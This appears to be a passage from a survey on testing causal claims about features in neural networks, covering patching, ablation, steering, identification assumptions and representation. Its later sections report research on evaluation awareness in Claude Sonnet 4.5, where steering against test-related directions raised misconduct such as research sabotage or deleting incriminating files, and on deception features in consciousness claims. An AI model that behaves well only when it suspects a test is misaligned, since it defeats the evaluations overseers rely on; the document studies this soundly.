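The first result is the most damaging, because a search that would have succeeded with any target provides hardly any evidence for the one the researchers chose. This doesn't prove that the carry signal is spurious, and the model might still store a carry in a more complicated form that these searches can't find.

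The three checks are the closest thing to safeguards in the paper. Sutter and colleagues do not offer a fixed procedure, partly because their definition requires the two directions to be "causally independent", a term they leave informal. They treat perpendicular directions as a warning sign, but parasites are not always perpendicular. Most readers know enough grammar to see that the link between gender and verbs is wrong, but it would be much harder to say in advance which connections are absurd for a feature labelled "deception".

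### More than one explanation can pass

A parasite is a wrong explanation that passes the test. Several incompatible explanations can also all pass perfectly, so the test gives no reason to prefer one.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed whether exactly one of two inputs was true. A network can do this by checking that at least one input is true and then that they are not both true, or by checking separately for the first without the second and the second without the first. The researchers tested two candidate procedures and found perfect implementations of both in the same network, each in several places.

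Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite order, first finding a small part of the network that could do the task alone and then interpreting its neurons. Many different parts reproduced the network's answers without error, and each had several interpretations that fitted its activations. They don't conclude that all explanations are worthless. Two explanations that predict or control a network equally well may both be acceptable if that is their only purpose. But reproducing the network's answers perfectly isn't enough to show that a neuron means one thing rather than another.

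In larger models, the outcome depends on how freely researchers may search for a match between a network and a procedure. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a search that may reshape activations in any reversible way can match any network to any procedure. The main assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. A flexible enough search can then treat each activation as an entry in a lookup table and assign it whatever value the procedure requires.

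The researchers confirmed this on the task with Mary and John, using language models with random weights. These models can't do the task, but after the search, swaps gave the expected answer 100% of the time. The search also succeeded with the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task either. As training went on, however, the search needed less and less flexibility to succeed. The simplest search that still succeeds may therefore be more informative than the best score.

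Restricting the search to straight directions avoids this extreme result, but this assumes that the model stores information that way. Some information probably isn't stored like that, and a restricted search would miss it. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow, and a unique answer would require further assumptions about the network.

Labels for neurons and SAE features are less prone to this problem because researchers choose the unit before testing the effect of swapping it. The problem returns when they try thousands of features and report the one that works best. This may explain why SAEs with partly random directions performed almost as well as trained ones on causal editing. Repeating the whole search on a model with random weights shows how much of the success comes from searching.

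### States the model never reaches

In the two-number example, the swap produced (0, 1), a state that no text produces by itself. The model's behavior in such a state may reveal little about how it normally works. Makelov and colleagues also measured the effect of swapping along their MLP direction. Before the swap, the layer's output differed only slightly between sentences with Mary first and sentences with John first. Afterwards, the difference was large and in the opposite direction.

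Steering carries a greater risk, because the researcher can choose a value that the feature never normally has. For example, Ma and colleagues raised supposed reasoning features by twice their highest normal activation. Accuracy on science questions fell to 13.6% when they did this with one of the features, but the drop may be due more to the size of the increase than to what the feature represents.

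The usual control is to record a feature's activation on ordinary text and keep the intervention within that range. Trying several strengths also helps, since an effect that appears only near the top of the range may not occur on most text. Suppose the invented feature 2,071, labelled "train delays", activates between 1 and 8 on nearly all reports of late trains. If the model mentions trains only when a researcher sets the feature to 40, the experiment provides almost no evidence about what the feature does in those reports.

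However, a combination of feature values can be abnormal even when each value is within its normal range. Suppose two features are always both 1 or both −1 in ordinary text. Setting only the first to −1 when both are 1 produces the pair (−1, 1), which never occurs in ordinary text. The diagonal swap has the same weakness. After the swap, the value along the diagonal is 1/√2, the same as in the source text, so checking only that value would not reveal the problem. Researchers need to compare the whole activation with activations from ordinary text, for example by measuring its distance from the nearest one.

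Even this may not be enough. According to *Parasite Features*, a swap may produce an activation that is common in the model, but not on that kind of input. In the gender example, the activation for "The man" could come to resemble one for a plural subject. Conversely, unusual activations are not always harmful. The paper cites a distinction by Grant and colleagues between changes that only affect directions the model ignores, which are harmless, and changes that open hidden routes to the output.

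### When other parts take over

An ablation can miss a feature that the model uses. Suppose features A and B both respond to late trains, and either is enough to make the model mention a missed meeting. Removing only one of them changes nothing because the other is still there. A researcher who tests them one at a time would wrongly conclude that the model uses neither.

In some models, backup components become active only when an earlier component is removed. Makelov and colleagues cite research by McGrath and colleagues (2023) that found this effect. GPT-2 Small's backup components, mentioned earlier, are an example.

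For this task, Wu and colleagues searched each attention head of one layer for the order of the names. After a swap in any single head, the model never gave the expected answer (0%). Swaps in the two most important heads together produced it less than 20% of the time, and swaps in the combined output of the layer's attention heads produced it about 48% of the time. This experiment used swaps rather than ablations, and the heads contributed jointly instead of replacing each other. A null result can still mislead in a similar way, because testing only single heads would have found nothing in an important layer.

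The corresponding control is to ablate a feature and its suspected backups together. If accuracy is 95% without A, 95% without B and 40% without both, each feature was compensating for the loss of the other. To find likely backups, researchers can look for features that become more active when they ablate the first one. They can also hold those features at their normal values during the ablation, which prevents them from compensating.

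Joint ablation can mislead because removing many features may damage the model in general. Researchers should therefore compare the result with that of ablating other groups of features of the same size and similar activity. There is also no obvious point at which to stop adding features to the group, and removing enough of them will eventually lower performance whether or not the original feature mattered.

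The carry experiment shows that a small effect can be hard to interpret. When Sutter and colleagues removed the plane, accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points, which suggests that the model doesn't need it. They acknowledge that other components might have compensated, so they treat the result as strong evidence rather than proof. They can rely on it more because the other checks support the same conclusion.

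### Changes beyond the target

An intervention meant to change one property may change others. The output then moves, but not necessarily for the reason the label gives.

Sutter and colleagues give an example from a third task, in which Llama 3.1 8B read sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and judged whether the sentiment was positive or negative. The answer should depend on the adjectives. The researchers trained a swap to make the answer depend on the subject instead, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. Swapping between a food sentence and an entertainment sentence multiplied the odds of the chosen answer by about 37.

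Swapping between two sentences about food shifted the odds by a factor of about 4, even though the subject category is the same in both and the swap shouldn't matter. The shift came partly from the training, which rewarded the model for moving towards "negative" even when both sentences were about food. But it shows why researchers should include swaps that ought to change nothing. Someone who tested only pairs from different categories would have found the factor of 37 but missed this effect.

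Another comparison is to push the model equally hard in a random direction. If the result is the same, the effect isn't specific to the feature's direction. The comparison can mislead if the random change is much smaller. In the carry experiment, removing random planes left accuracy at 99.12% on average, with a variation of about 0.13 points over ten trials. This is a poor baseline for the 98.8%, because removing a random plane barely changes the activation. Activations in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions, so a random plane contains on average only 0.05% of an activation's squared length. A fairer control would remove as much of the activation as removing the tested plane did, or add a random change of the same length.

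Comparing an intervention with random directions can reveal an effect that any disturbance would have, but it can't show that a label is right. Yavuz's capital-city neurons easily beat random neurons but still carried little information about which capital was correct. Researchers can separately measure side effects. For a feature labelled "train delays", they could turn the feature down and check that the model still writes normally about punctual trains, late parcels and cancelled flights. If it can't write normally about any of the three, the intervention has affected much more than train delays.

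Checking related outputs that should change is equally useful. Makelov and colleagues note that editing one fact in a model often fails to change others that follow from it. If an edited model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome but still recommends the Paris metro for getting there, the edit has changed its answer about the tower's location but not what it uses to give directions.

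## What a causal claim about a feature must state

An experiment can count against a label only if the label predicts something. The label "French text" alone doesn't settle whether the feature should be active on an English article about Paris, or what the model should write if a researcher turns the feature off. Since 2020, several papers have proposed what researchers should add to a label so that an experiment could prove it wrong.

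### Hypotheses that can fail

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition. One of their examples was saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a model's decision. Many of these methods produced nearly the same maps after researchers replaced all the model's weights with random ones. Another was a neuron that seemed to track whether a text was positive or negative. When researchers removed it, the model detected sentiment almost as well as before.

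To show what they wanted instead, Leavitt and Morcos took a vague hypothesis about selective neurons (neurons that respond much more to some kinds of input than to others) and improved it in steps:

- **Very weak:** selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function. No result could contradict this, because "foundation" has no definite meaning.
- **Weak:** if selectivity is important, researchers should find selective neurons. This could turn out false, but some selective neurons might exist by chance.
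- **Average:** if selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy.
- **Strong:** ablating neurons that are selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, and the most selective neurons should matter most. If the network relies more on directions spread across many neurons, removing a "curve" direction should do more damage than removing single neurons.

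The strong version names a rival explanation and the result that would support it. The two researchers point out that the word "necessary" still needs care. Ablation shows what a trained network depends on, but the network might have learned to work without selective neurons if training had discouraged them. Networks they trained with a penalty on selectivity still worked, and some worked better.

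Leavitt and Morcos considered intuition the right place to start, but complained that researchers stopped there. Barez and colleagues cite several papers from 2025 and 2026 that again ask for falsifiable and reproducible claims, so the field evidently hasn't settled the matter.

### Three levels of claim

A claim can be falsifiable and still go beyond its evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims with a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Here is how it applies to an invented feature labelled "French text":

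| Level | Claim about the feature | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Association | It is more active on French passages than on passages in other languages | Its activations on a varied set of texts |
| Intervention | Turning it off makes the model less likely, on average, to continue French passages in French | Runs with and without the edit on many passages |
| Counterfactual | The model answered this question in French, and would have answered in English if the feature had been off | The same run again with only the feature changed, and a statement of what else stays fixed |

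Evidence from one level doesn't justify a claim at the next. Joshi and colleagues put automated labels at the first level, because a good score shows only that the label predicts the feature's activation. Ablation and patching belong to the second level.

For the example in the table, a researcher can run the network twice on the same question, with the same random seed, and change one feature in the second run. In medicine, this comparison is impossible because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. The view that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision therefore seems too pessimistic for this example.

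Counterfactuals about concepts are harder. Suppose the claim is that the model would have answered in English if it had not taken the question for French. The researcher has to decide which activations would count as not taking it for French, and whether other features may react to the edit or should keep their original values. The researcher can't settle either question by rerunning the model.

Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence for them. About half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. Those claims may still be correct, and the researchers who made them may not have meant the stronger reading. The count depends on assigning verbs to levels, and Joshi and colleagues treat "encodes", among other words, as potentially counterfactual. Many researchers who write that a layer encodes sentiment mean only that a probe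 can read it there, and a probe is enough to show that. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that such wording may be a convention of the field.

### Estimands and identification

The exact quantity that an experiment is meant to measure is its estimand. For the second claim in the table, it could be

$$E = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[P(\text{French} \mid x) - P(\text{French} \mid x,\ f \leftarrow 0)\big]$$

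Here *D* is a collection of French passages, *x* is one of them, and *P* is the probability that the model continues in French. The second probability comes from a run in which the researcher sets the feature, *f*, to zero. If the model continues in French 98% of the time normally and 70% of the time after the edit, *E* is 0.28. A researcher who replaces *f* with its average, uses chat messages as *D*, or measures only the next token is estimating a different quantity. Two papers could therefore report different effects of the French feature and both be correct.

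A quantity is identified if the available evidence and assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model refusing harmful requests. Suppose the activations in one layer accurately predict whether the model will refuse. An earlier layer might contain something that influences both those activations and the refusal. The prediction would then be just as accurate even if changing the later layer had no effect on refusal, so observation alone can't identify that effect.

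Explanations that fit all the evidence equally well form an equivalence class. If every French passage in a dataset comes from a newspaper in France, then "French text" and "news from France" belong to the same class, and more passages from the same newspapers won't separate them. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Testing the feature on a French recipe or an English report on French politics could similarly separate the two explanations.

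SAEs have a version of this problem. If an autoencoder only had to rebuild activations, it could mix the numbers for two concepts, such as speech and music, and unmix them in the decoder without losing accuracy. The penalty on active features rules out many such mixtures, but several sparse solutions may still do about equally well. A researcher may therefore label features in one SAE that another equally good SAE would not contain.

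How much of this uncertainty matters depends on what the features are used for. According to Joshi and colleagues, a detector that only has to separate two classes can tolerate a lot of mixing between features. Steering may need only the right group of related features, while editing a single fact requires separating the individual features.

### Why a result may not carry over to other prompts

Even a well-identified effect is an average over particular prompts. Suppose turning off the French feature lowers the share of French continuations by 60 percentage points on very short prompts, where the model has few other clues, but by only 5 points on long passages. The average effect on a new collection is

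$$E_{\text{new}} = \sum_k q_k E_k$$

where *q<sub>k</sub>* is the share of prompts of type *k* and *E<sub>k</sub>* is the effect on that type. If 90% of the test prompts are short, the average is 54.5 points. If only 10% of the prompts in actual use are short, it is 10.5. Both figures are correct, and a researcher who knew the effect on each type could have calculated one from the other. No such calculation is possible if the new collection contains a type that nobody tested, such as French questions with instructions to answer in English.

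Transportability is the study of when causal results carry over to new settings. Joshi and colleagues think it could explain why some edits to a model's facts stop working when a user paraphrases the question, and why some probes fail on text unlike their training data. A claim about a feature should therefore name the kinds of prompts it covers and, ideally, explain why the effect should be similar across them.

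### An audit of unstated assumptions

In economics, researchers who claim that one thing causes another are expected to state the assumptions under which their data would show it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want the same rule for interpretability. They list assumptions that four common methods rely on:

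| Method | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | The patched parts include every causal route to the output. The patch opens no dormant route. The chosen measure captures the behaviour in question. |
| Sparse autoencoders | The features match the model's own units. None of them splits into simpler ones. Each stands for one concept. Together they include everything that affects the output. |
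| Causal abstraction (matching parts of a network to the steps of a simpler procedure) | The match still holds during interventions. The search finds real matches, not statistical accidents. |
| Probing with ablation | The concept sits in single neurons or a small subspace. The ablation removes all of it. The change in behaviour reflects that concept. |

Someone who claims only that zeroing a feature makes French continuations less likely needs none of the four assumptions for SAEs, because the feature could be any direction the researcher chose to edit. These assumptions matter if the claim is that the feature is the model's own unit for French. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues that casts doubt on such claims. It found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data, so the smaller SAE was incomplete.

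To find out how often papers state such assumptions, Lin and Liu first audited ten, with one person coding them. They chose the papers to cover different methods and venues, and included work by Bricken et al., Huang et al. and Makelov et al. None had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some of the assumptions and four stated none. Five papers used a good result on some metric to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions. Three others added caveats but didn't clearly separate the two.

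In a second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers using only their abstracts and basic details such as title, venue and year. They again found no section on identification assumptions, but an abstract is unlikely to contain one, so this result doesn't show whether the full papers did. The coders agreed on how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions in only 57% of cases. Either 19 or 26 of the papers used a metric in place of an argument about identification, depending on how the researchers resolved the coders' disagreements.

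The first audit has weaknesses too. Lin and Liu write that Huang and colleagues assumed single neurons were appropriate causal units, but Huang and colleagues tested that assumption and concluded that single neurons were probably not the best unit. Their paper had no separate section for its assumptions. The audit is better evidence that papers rarely collect their assumptions in one place than that researchers ignore them.

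Lin and Liu recommend that a paper's abstract state whether it makes a causal claim and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. The main text should number the assumptions and give reasons to believe them. For each core assumption, it should include a test, a measure of how much the result depends on it, or a statement of what finding would count against it. The paper should also explain how its conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

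They consider three objections. The first is that interpretability is engineering rather than causal science, and they reply that engineers can avoid causal words. The second is that formal rules are premature in a young field. They answer that they are only asking researchers to state what their experiments already assume, not imposing a particular causal theory. The third is that people would fill the new section with boilerplate, and the only remedy they can offer is guidance to reviewers. This last objection seems the most serious, because "We assume that the patch opens no dormant route" is easy to write, and most of the value lies in testing it.

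### When a part of a network represents a concept

Researchers often go beyond a stated effect and say that a feature represents French. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, proposed two conditions for this stronger claim, which Ronge and colleagues adopted. One concerns when a part of the network is active, and the other concerns its role in the prediction. They correspond to people's abilities to recognise what a learned concept applies to and to perform tasks with it. Both conditions come in degrees, so a part can represent a concept more or less well.

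Freiesleben uses these conditions to criticise a well-known 2017 study of image classifiers by Bau and colleagues. They matched units to concepts by comparing the area of an image where a unit was active with the area people had marked as, for example, an airplane. They measured overlap as the shared area divided by the total area covered by either one. A unit counted as a match at an overlap of just 4%, and the best published examples reached only about 30%. In follow-up work, removing units lowered accuracy on the related class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case.

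One network had 37 units for "airplane", and Freiesleben infers that removing all of them would probably do little harm. That inference needs a direct test, since 37 units that serve the same function could each look dispensable if removed one at a time. He ends by challenging researchers to show him a network in which units are active with human concepts and removing those units destroys the concepts' role in prediction.

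*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for a particular task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Harding illustrates the third criterion with a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A natural explanation is that the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb, but this makes sense only if something inside the model can misrepresent a word.

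The third criterion matters for labels. Suppose the "French text" feature is also active on an Italian passage. The model may be mistaking Italian for French, or the label may be too narrow because the feature stands for Romance languages. For Harding, a representation is incorrect if it leads the rest of the system to treat the input as having a property it lacks. If the model continues the Italian passage in French, and stops doing so when a researcher turns the feature off, that suggests a mistake. If it uses the feature to continue in good Italian, the wider label fits better. Without such a test, people could blame the model whenever a label's prediction was wrong.

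*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same criteria to a network that compares pairs of inputs. One part of the network carries information about whether two faces show the same expression. When that part misrepresents two different inputs as the same, the error helps explain the network's wrong answer.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that defining representation relative to a task, as Harding does, makes each claim less general and so reduces how much it can explain. The paper also leaves out Harding's misrepresentation criterion, arguing that misrepresentation doesn't explain anything on its own. Harding doesn't present the criteria as strictly necessary and sufficient, so the disagreement is partly about what belongs in a definition. Naming the task is useful when testing a label. If turning off the French feature affects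 translation but not summaries, the label "represents French" leaves out that difference. Mistakes are also useful evidence about what a feature stands for, even if the possibility of error isn't part of the definition.

In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner adopt the three criteria and argue that probes provide evidence only for the first. They compare a probe to equipment that can read a word from the ripples after someone throws block letters into a pond. To show that a model uses the information, researchers need an intervention that has the effect the hypothesis predicts, and a general disturbance to the model must not explain that effect.

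A 2021 experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues tested how BERT chooses verbs. In "The girl that the teachers see ___ tall", the missing verb is outside the clause about the teachers, so it should agree with "girl". The researchers trained probes to detect whether a word is inside such a clause, then used the probes' directions to shift the activation towards "inside" or "outside". If BERT uses this information, shifting towards "inside" should cause more agreement errors, and shifting towards "outside" should cause fewer. General damage from the intervention might explain the extra errors but is unlikely to make the model more accurate. Predicting both effects is therefore a much more demanding test than predicting only that performance will fall.

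### The case for loose labels

Most labels will never meet these standards. If testing one label took 1,000 runs of the model, testing all 34 million features in Anthropic's largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet would take 34 billion runs, and someone would also have to write suitable prompts for each feature. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that interventions take a lot of resources, and that methods that work in practice might be enough for exploration. Untested labels also give researchers somewhere to start. Someone who wants to study how a model handles French can search the database for "French" and test 20 candidates instead of millions.

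This defence depends on the labels finding useful features better than chance, which researchers can measure. Results so far are mixed. When Huang and colleagues used GPT-4's labels to select neurons, the labels mostly did no better than random choice, but human judgements of features worked well in Marks and colleagues' SHIFT experiment. A team could estimate the failure rate of its own labels by fully testing a random sample. A sample of 300 features would give an estimate accurate to within about six percentage points.

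Nanda and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that researchers should judge a method by whether it succeeds on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task matters only if it carries over to the real goal, which requires ruling out explanations that would work on one but not the other. This is a good reason to test on varied prompts but a weaker reason to require identification in every case, since a team that has tested a monitor thoroughly under realistic conditions may not need to know exactly what its features represent. Joshi and colleagues accept that such testing partly addresses reliability.

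People can reasonably search with untested labels, but they should specify the causal claim once a conclusion depends on a label. They should then test the claim on prompts that weren't used to choose the feature.

### A specification for "French text"

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that a model uses a particular feature to keep writing in French. The numbers below are invented for this example. In a real study, the researcher would have to choose them before running the experiment.

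- **Claim:** The feature is active on French text, and by itself makes the model more likely to continue in French.
- **Scope:** The claim covers one named model and ordinary prose passages of 100 to 200 tokens. It doesn't cover mixed-language text, requests to translate, or whether the model understands French.
- **Predicted effect:** The researcher takes 400 French passages and their English translations. On each French passage, they set the feature to its average value on the translation, and the share of continuations in French falls by at least 20 percentage points. On each English passage, they set it to its average value on the French version, and the share of continuations in French rises by at least 20 points. The text stays fluent and on the same subject.
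- **Refuting result:** Either change is smaller than 20 points, the English passages turn into Spanish or Italian as often as into French, the text breaks down, or equally large edits to other features do the same.

The usual controls and input tests would accompany this. If nearly all the unedited passages continue in their own language, using 400 passages of each kind keeps the sampling error within about five percentage points, so a large effect is unlikely to go undetected by chance.

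Including "by itself" in the claim makes a null result easier to interpret. The model may keep writing in French because the French words already in the passage are enough, or because other features compensate for the edit. Either way, the claim is false as written, although a claim about a group of features might still be true. If the edit turns English passages into French, Spanish and Italian about equally often, "Romance languages" becomes the better candidate label, and the researcher needs new passages to test it.

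## Labels such as deception and test awareness in claims about AI systems

An error in a label such as "deception" matters more than labelling a feature "French text" when it responds to all Romance languages. Researchers have used labels like "deception" to argue about whether a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, and about whether its denials of consciousness are honest. In both cases they also ran interventions, so the labels have more support than most.

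### Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before releasing a model, AI companies test it in invented situations that give it a chance to misbehave. If the model behaves well only because it recognises the test, the results are a poor guide to how it will behave in ordinary use. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, often wrote that such a situation looked like a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how researchers then looked for related features inside the model.

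The researchers trained an SAE on a middle layer and compared the final model with an earlier version from post-training (the later stage of training, which shapes how a model responds to users). On the tests of misconduct, several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activation had risen most. The researchers chose four, labelled "Fake or suspicious content", "Fictional content and entities", "Machine-generated text" and "Rationalism and AI safety". People had replaced the automated labels for all four, based on the texts that activate each feature and the tokens it directly promotes. The same top-ten lists included "Colons after JSON field names in schemas", so choosing these four took some judgement about which labels were relevant.

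The researchers added six more SAE features, with labels such as "Living in a simulation or dream", and four directions built from pairs of prompts. For one direction, they took the activation on a prompt describing a test and subtracted the activation on a prompt describing a conversation with a user. None of the ten SAE features is labeled "test awareness", and the closest label is "Lessons or tests from fate or God". Anthropic uses "evaluation awareness" to name what the directions might represent or support.

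The researchers then steered against each of the 14 directions at every token. This differs from switching a feature off, because it subtracts a fixed amount even where the feature is already inactive. All 14 directions made the model mention tests less often on the main set of prompts, but the effect on misconduct varied:

| Test | Normally mentions a test | Normal misconduct | Misconduct when steered | Misconduct by the older Claude Sonnet 4 |
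|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

As a control, the researchers steered against ten random SAE features on the first test. This reduced mentions of tests by less and never led to misconduct. The largest effect, misconduct on eight or nine prompts out of 100, is therefore unlikely to come from disturbance alone. A 1% effect is a single prompt, so it is much less certain. The control also has gaps, because the researchers matched the random features' strength to the labelled SAE features but not to the four directions from prompt pairs. They also chose the strengths partly to make the effects as visible as possible.

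Fortune (2025) reported that the model "often understands when it's being tested", and Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* makes a similar claim in its title. For many of these runs, the claim doesn't depend on a feature label, because the model wrote that it suspected a test. The labels matter for runs in which it didn't. In one such run, the model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test, but it deleted them when researchers steered against a "testing" direction. Anthropic treats this as suggestive evidence that unstated awareness contributed to the refusal, but acknowledges that the steering may simply have degraded the model's reasoning.

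Some of the directions may also represent wariness. The "Fake or suspicious content" feature promotes the words "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", so steering against it might make the model less alert to wrongdoing whether or not it suspects a test. Anthropic considers a similar explanation, that its directions mix test awareness with ethics, but thinks this is less likely because the prompt pairs don't refer to good or bad behaviour and the features don't seem to encode ethical concepts. Fraud is arguably an ethical concept, though. Researchers could check by steering against the feature in a realistic scenario where someone proposes a fraud and the model has no reason to suspect a test. If the model became more willing to help, "wariness" would be the better label.

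The researchers tested how much the features matter without steering, using 1,000 normal responses from the earlier version of the model. The features' activations on the prompts alone predicted only slightly better than chance whether the model would mention a test, and whether it would misbehave when it didn't mention one. These features therefore account for little of the variation in behaviour.

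The evidence supports a narrower claim, that directions related to fakeness, fiction and testing affect how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentions tests and, in some scenarios, whether it misbehaves. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, but that this doesn't require strategic deception, because recognising a test might just remind the model of its ethical principles. In the blog post *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that test awareness is the main reason for the model's better results, because the model improved in situations that could easily arise in ordinary use.

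In a later report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic writes that the model's internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use, but that test awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. A model can therefore encode the difference between tests and real use without that difference having much effect on its behaviour.

### Deception features and claims of consciousness

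Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, used feature labels to argue about honesty. They prompted models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to focus on their own focusing and to keep feeding their output back into their input. The models then usually described having some experience, but denied it after most control prompts. The researchers wanted to know whether these descriptions were role-play.

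For this they used Llama 3.3 70B and SAE features available through Goodfire's programming interface. The labels included "Acts of deception and dishonesty", "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". After the self-focus prompt, they asked the model whether it was subjectively conscious and steered with two to four of the features at once, in 50 trials for each direction. They also ran three checks:

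| Measure | Features turned down | Features turned up |
|---|---|---|
| Claims consciousness after the self-focus prompt | 96% | 16% |
| Claims experience after any of three control prompts | 0% | 0% |
| Truthful answers on TruthfulQA | 44% | 20% |
| Ratings of violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm content (1 is the lowest) | 1.00 to 1.35 | 1.00 to 2.05 |

Berg and colleagues argue that if the claims of consciousness were role-play, turning up the role-play and deception features should have made them more common. The claims became less common instead. They suggest that this result, taken at face value, implies that models may be role-playing their denials. They don't claim that any model is conscious.

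The label "deception" is not enough to support this argument, which assumes that turning up the features makes Llama deceive. It might only make Llama write about deception. With the features turned up, the model described itself as "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness" and called its words "a fabrication". Turning up a coffee feature made a smaller Llama model name coffee as its favourite drink, and turning up features about pretence might similarly make this one describe itself as pretending. In that case, it would deny being conscious whether or not the denial was honest. Role-play also complicates the label, because playing a character and lying both involve saying untrue things. Anthropic has reported an "internal conflation of roleplay with deception" in one of its own models.

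The best evidence for the researchers' reading comes from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Turning the features down gave more truthful answers than turning them up in 28 of the 29 categories they could compare, so the features affect more than talk about consciousness. But the paper gives no TruthfulQA score for the unsteered model. If Llama also scores about 44% without steering, as it did with the features turned down, then turning them down did not make it more truthful, and turning them up made it less so. Wrong answers on TruthfulQA may also be honest mistakes rather than deception.

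Steering a model against a direction derived from deception may increase fabrication instead of reducing it. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), researchers computed four directions from cases of deception and steered a model against each. At one strength, three of the directions reduced a judge's average score for fabrication from 6.2 to between 1.3 and 3.6. The fourth, computed from responses in which the model deceived without being instructed to, raised the score to 20.4, although the text stayed coherent. Six random directions gave scores between 4.1 and 10.5. At half the strength, the fourth direction lowered the score to 2.3.

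Berg and colleagues report no comparison with random features, which is a serious gap because steering can shift a model's answers to yes-or-no questions for reasons unrelated to the feature's meaning. *Introspection or entropy?*, which examines 14 open models, traces such shifts to how confident the model was in "yes" or "no" before steering. If Llama is nearly undecided after the self-focus prompt but confident in "no" after the control prompts, many kinds of steering might change its answer in the first case and none in the second. All six features shown separately shifted the answer the same way, which counts against pure noise. But these are hardly six independent tests, because features with related labels may have similar directions.

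Researchers could ask Llama questions with known answers, such as whether it has a body, and reverse the original question by asking whether it lacks subjective experience. If Llama answered "yes" to all of these when the features were turned down, the features would affect agreement rather than honesty.

The remaining dispute is whether turning the features down just weakens the training that teaches many models to deny being conscious. Berg and colleagues reply that it would then also have weakened other trained restrictions, such as those on violent or toxic content, but it didn't. This is some evidence against a general effect, but a model could learn to deny consciousness separately from learning to refuse harmful requests. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values* (2026) reports that an intervention called "safety ablation" raised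 how much three smaller models attributed a mind to themselves from 2.18 to 4.75 on a scale from 0 to 10. Berg and colleagues accept that they can't rule out some effect of this kind without testing models that haven't had the later training. They also accept that a model might imitate human descriptions of experience without representing this as role-play, in which case the role-play features would be irrelevant.

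The experiment is evidence that these features strongly influence whether Llama 3.3 70B claims to be conscious after one kind of prompt, but it doesn't show which answer is honest. Other researchers could still run the missing control. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* notes that the company has deprecated the interface, but Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* says the SAEs behind it are openly available.

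### Descriptions in full sentences

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, without using a list of labelled features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for several of Anthropic's models. An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a single activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding it accurately, which the researchers measure as

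$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}\rVert^2}$$

Here **h** is the activation, **ĥ** is its reconstruction and **h̄** is the average activation. FVE ("fraction of variance explained") is the same kind of measure as an SAE's explained variance, and is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always outputting the average. The trained NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

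The description doesn't appear in this formula, so a meaningless code would score well if the reconstructor could decode it. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score rose. To prevent this, the researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.5 to guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, and first trained both models on these readable summaries. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far in later training. When they paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French, the score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

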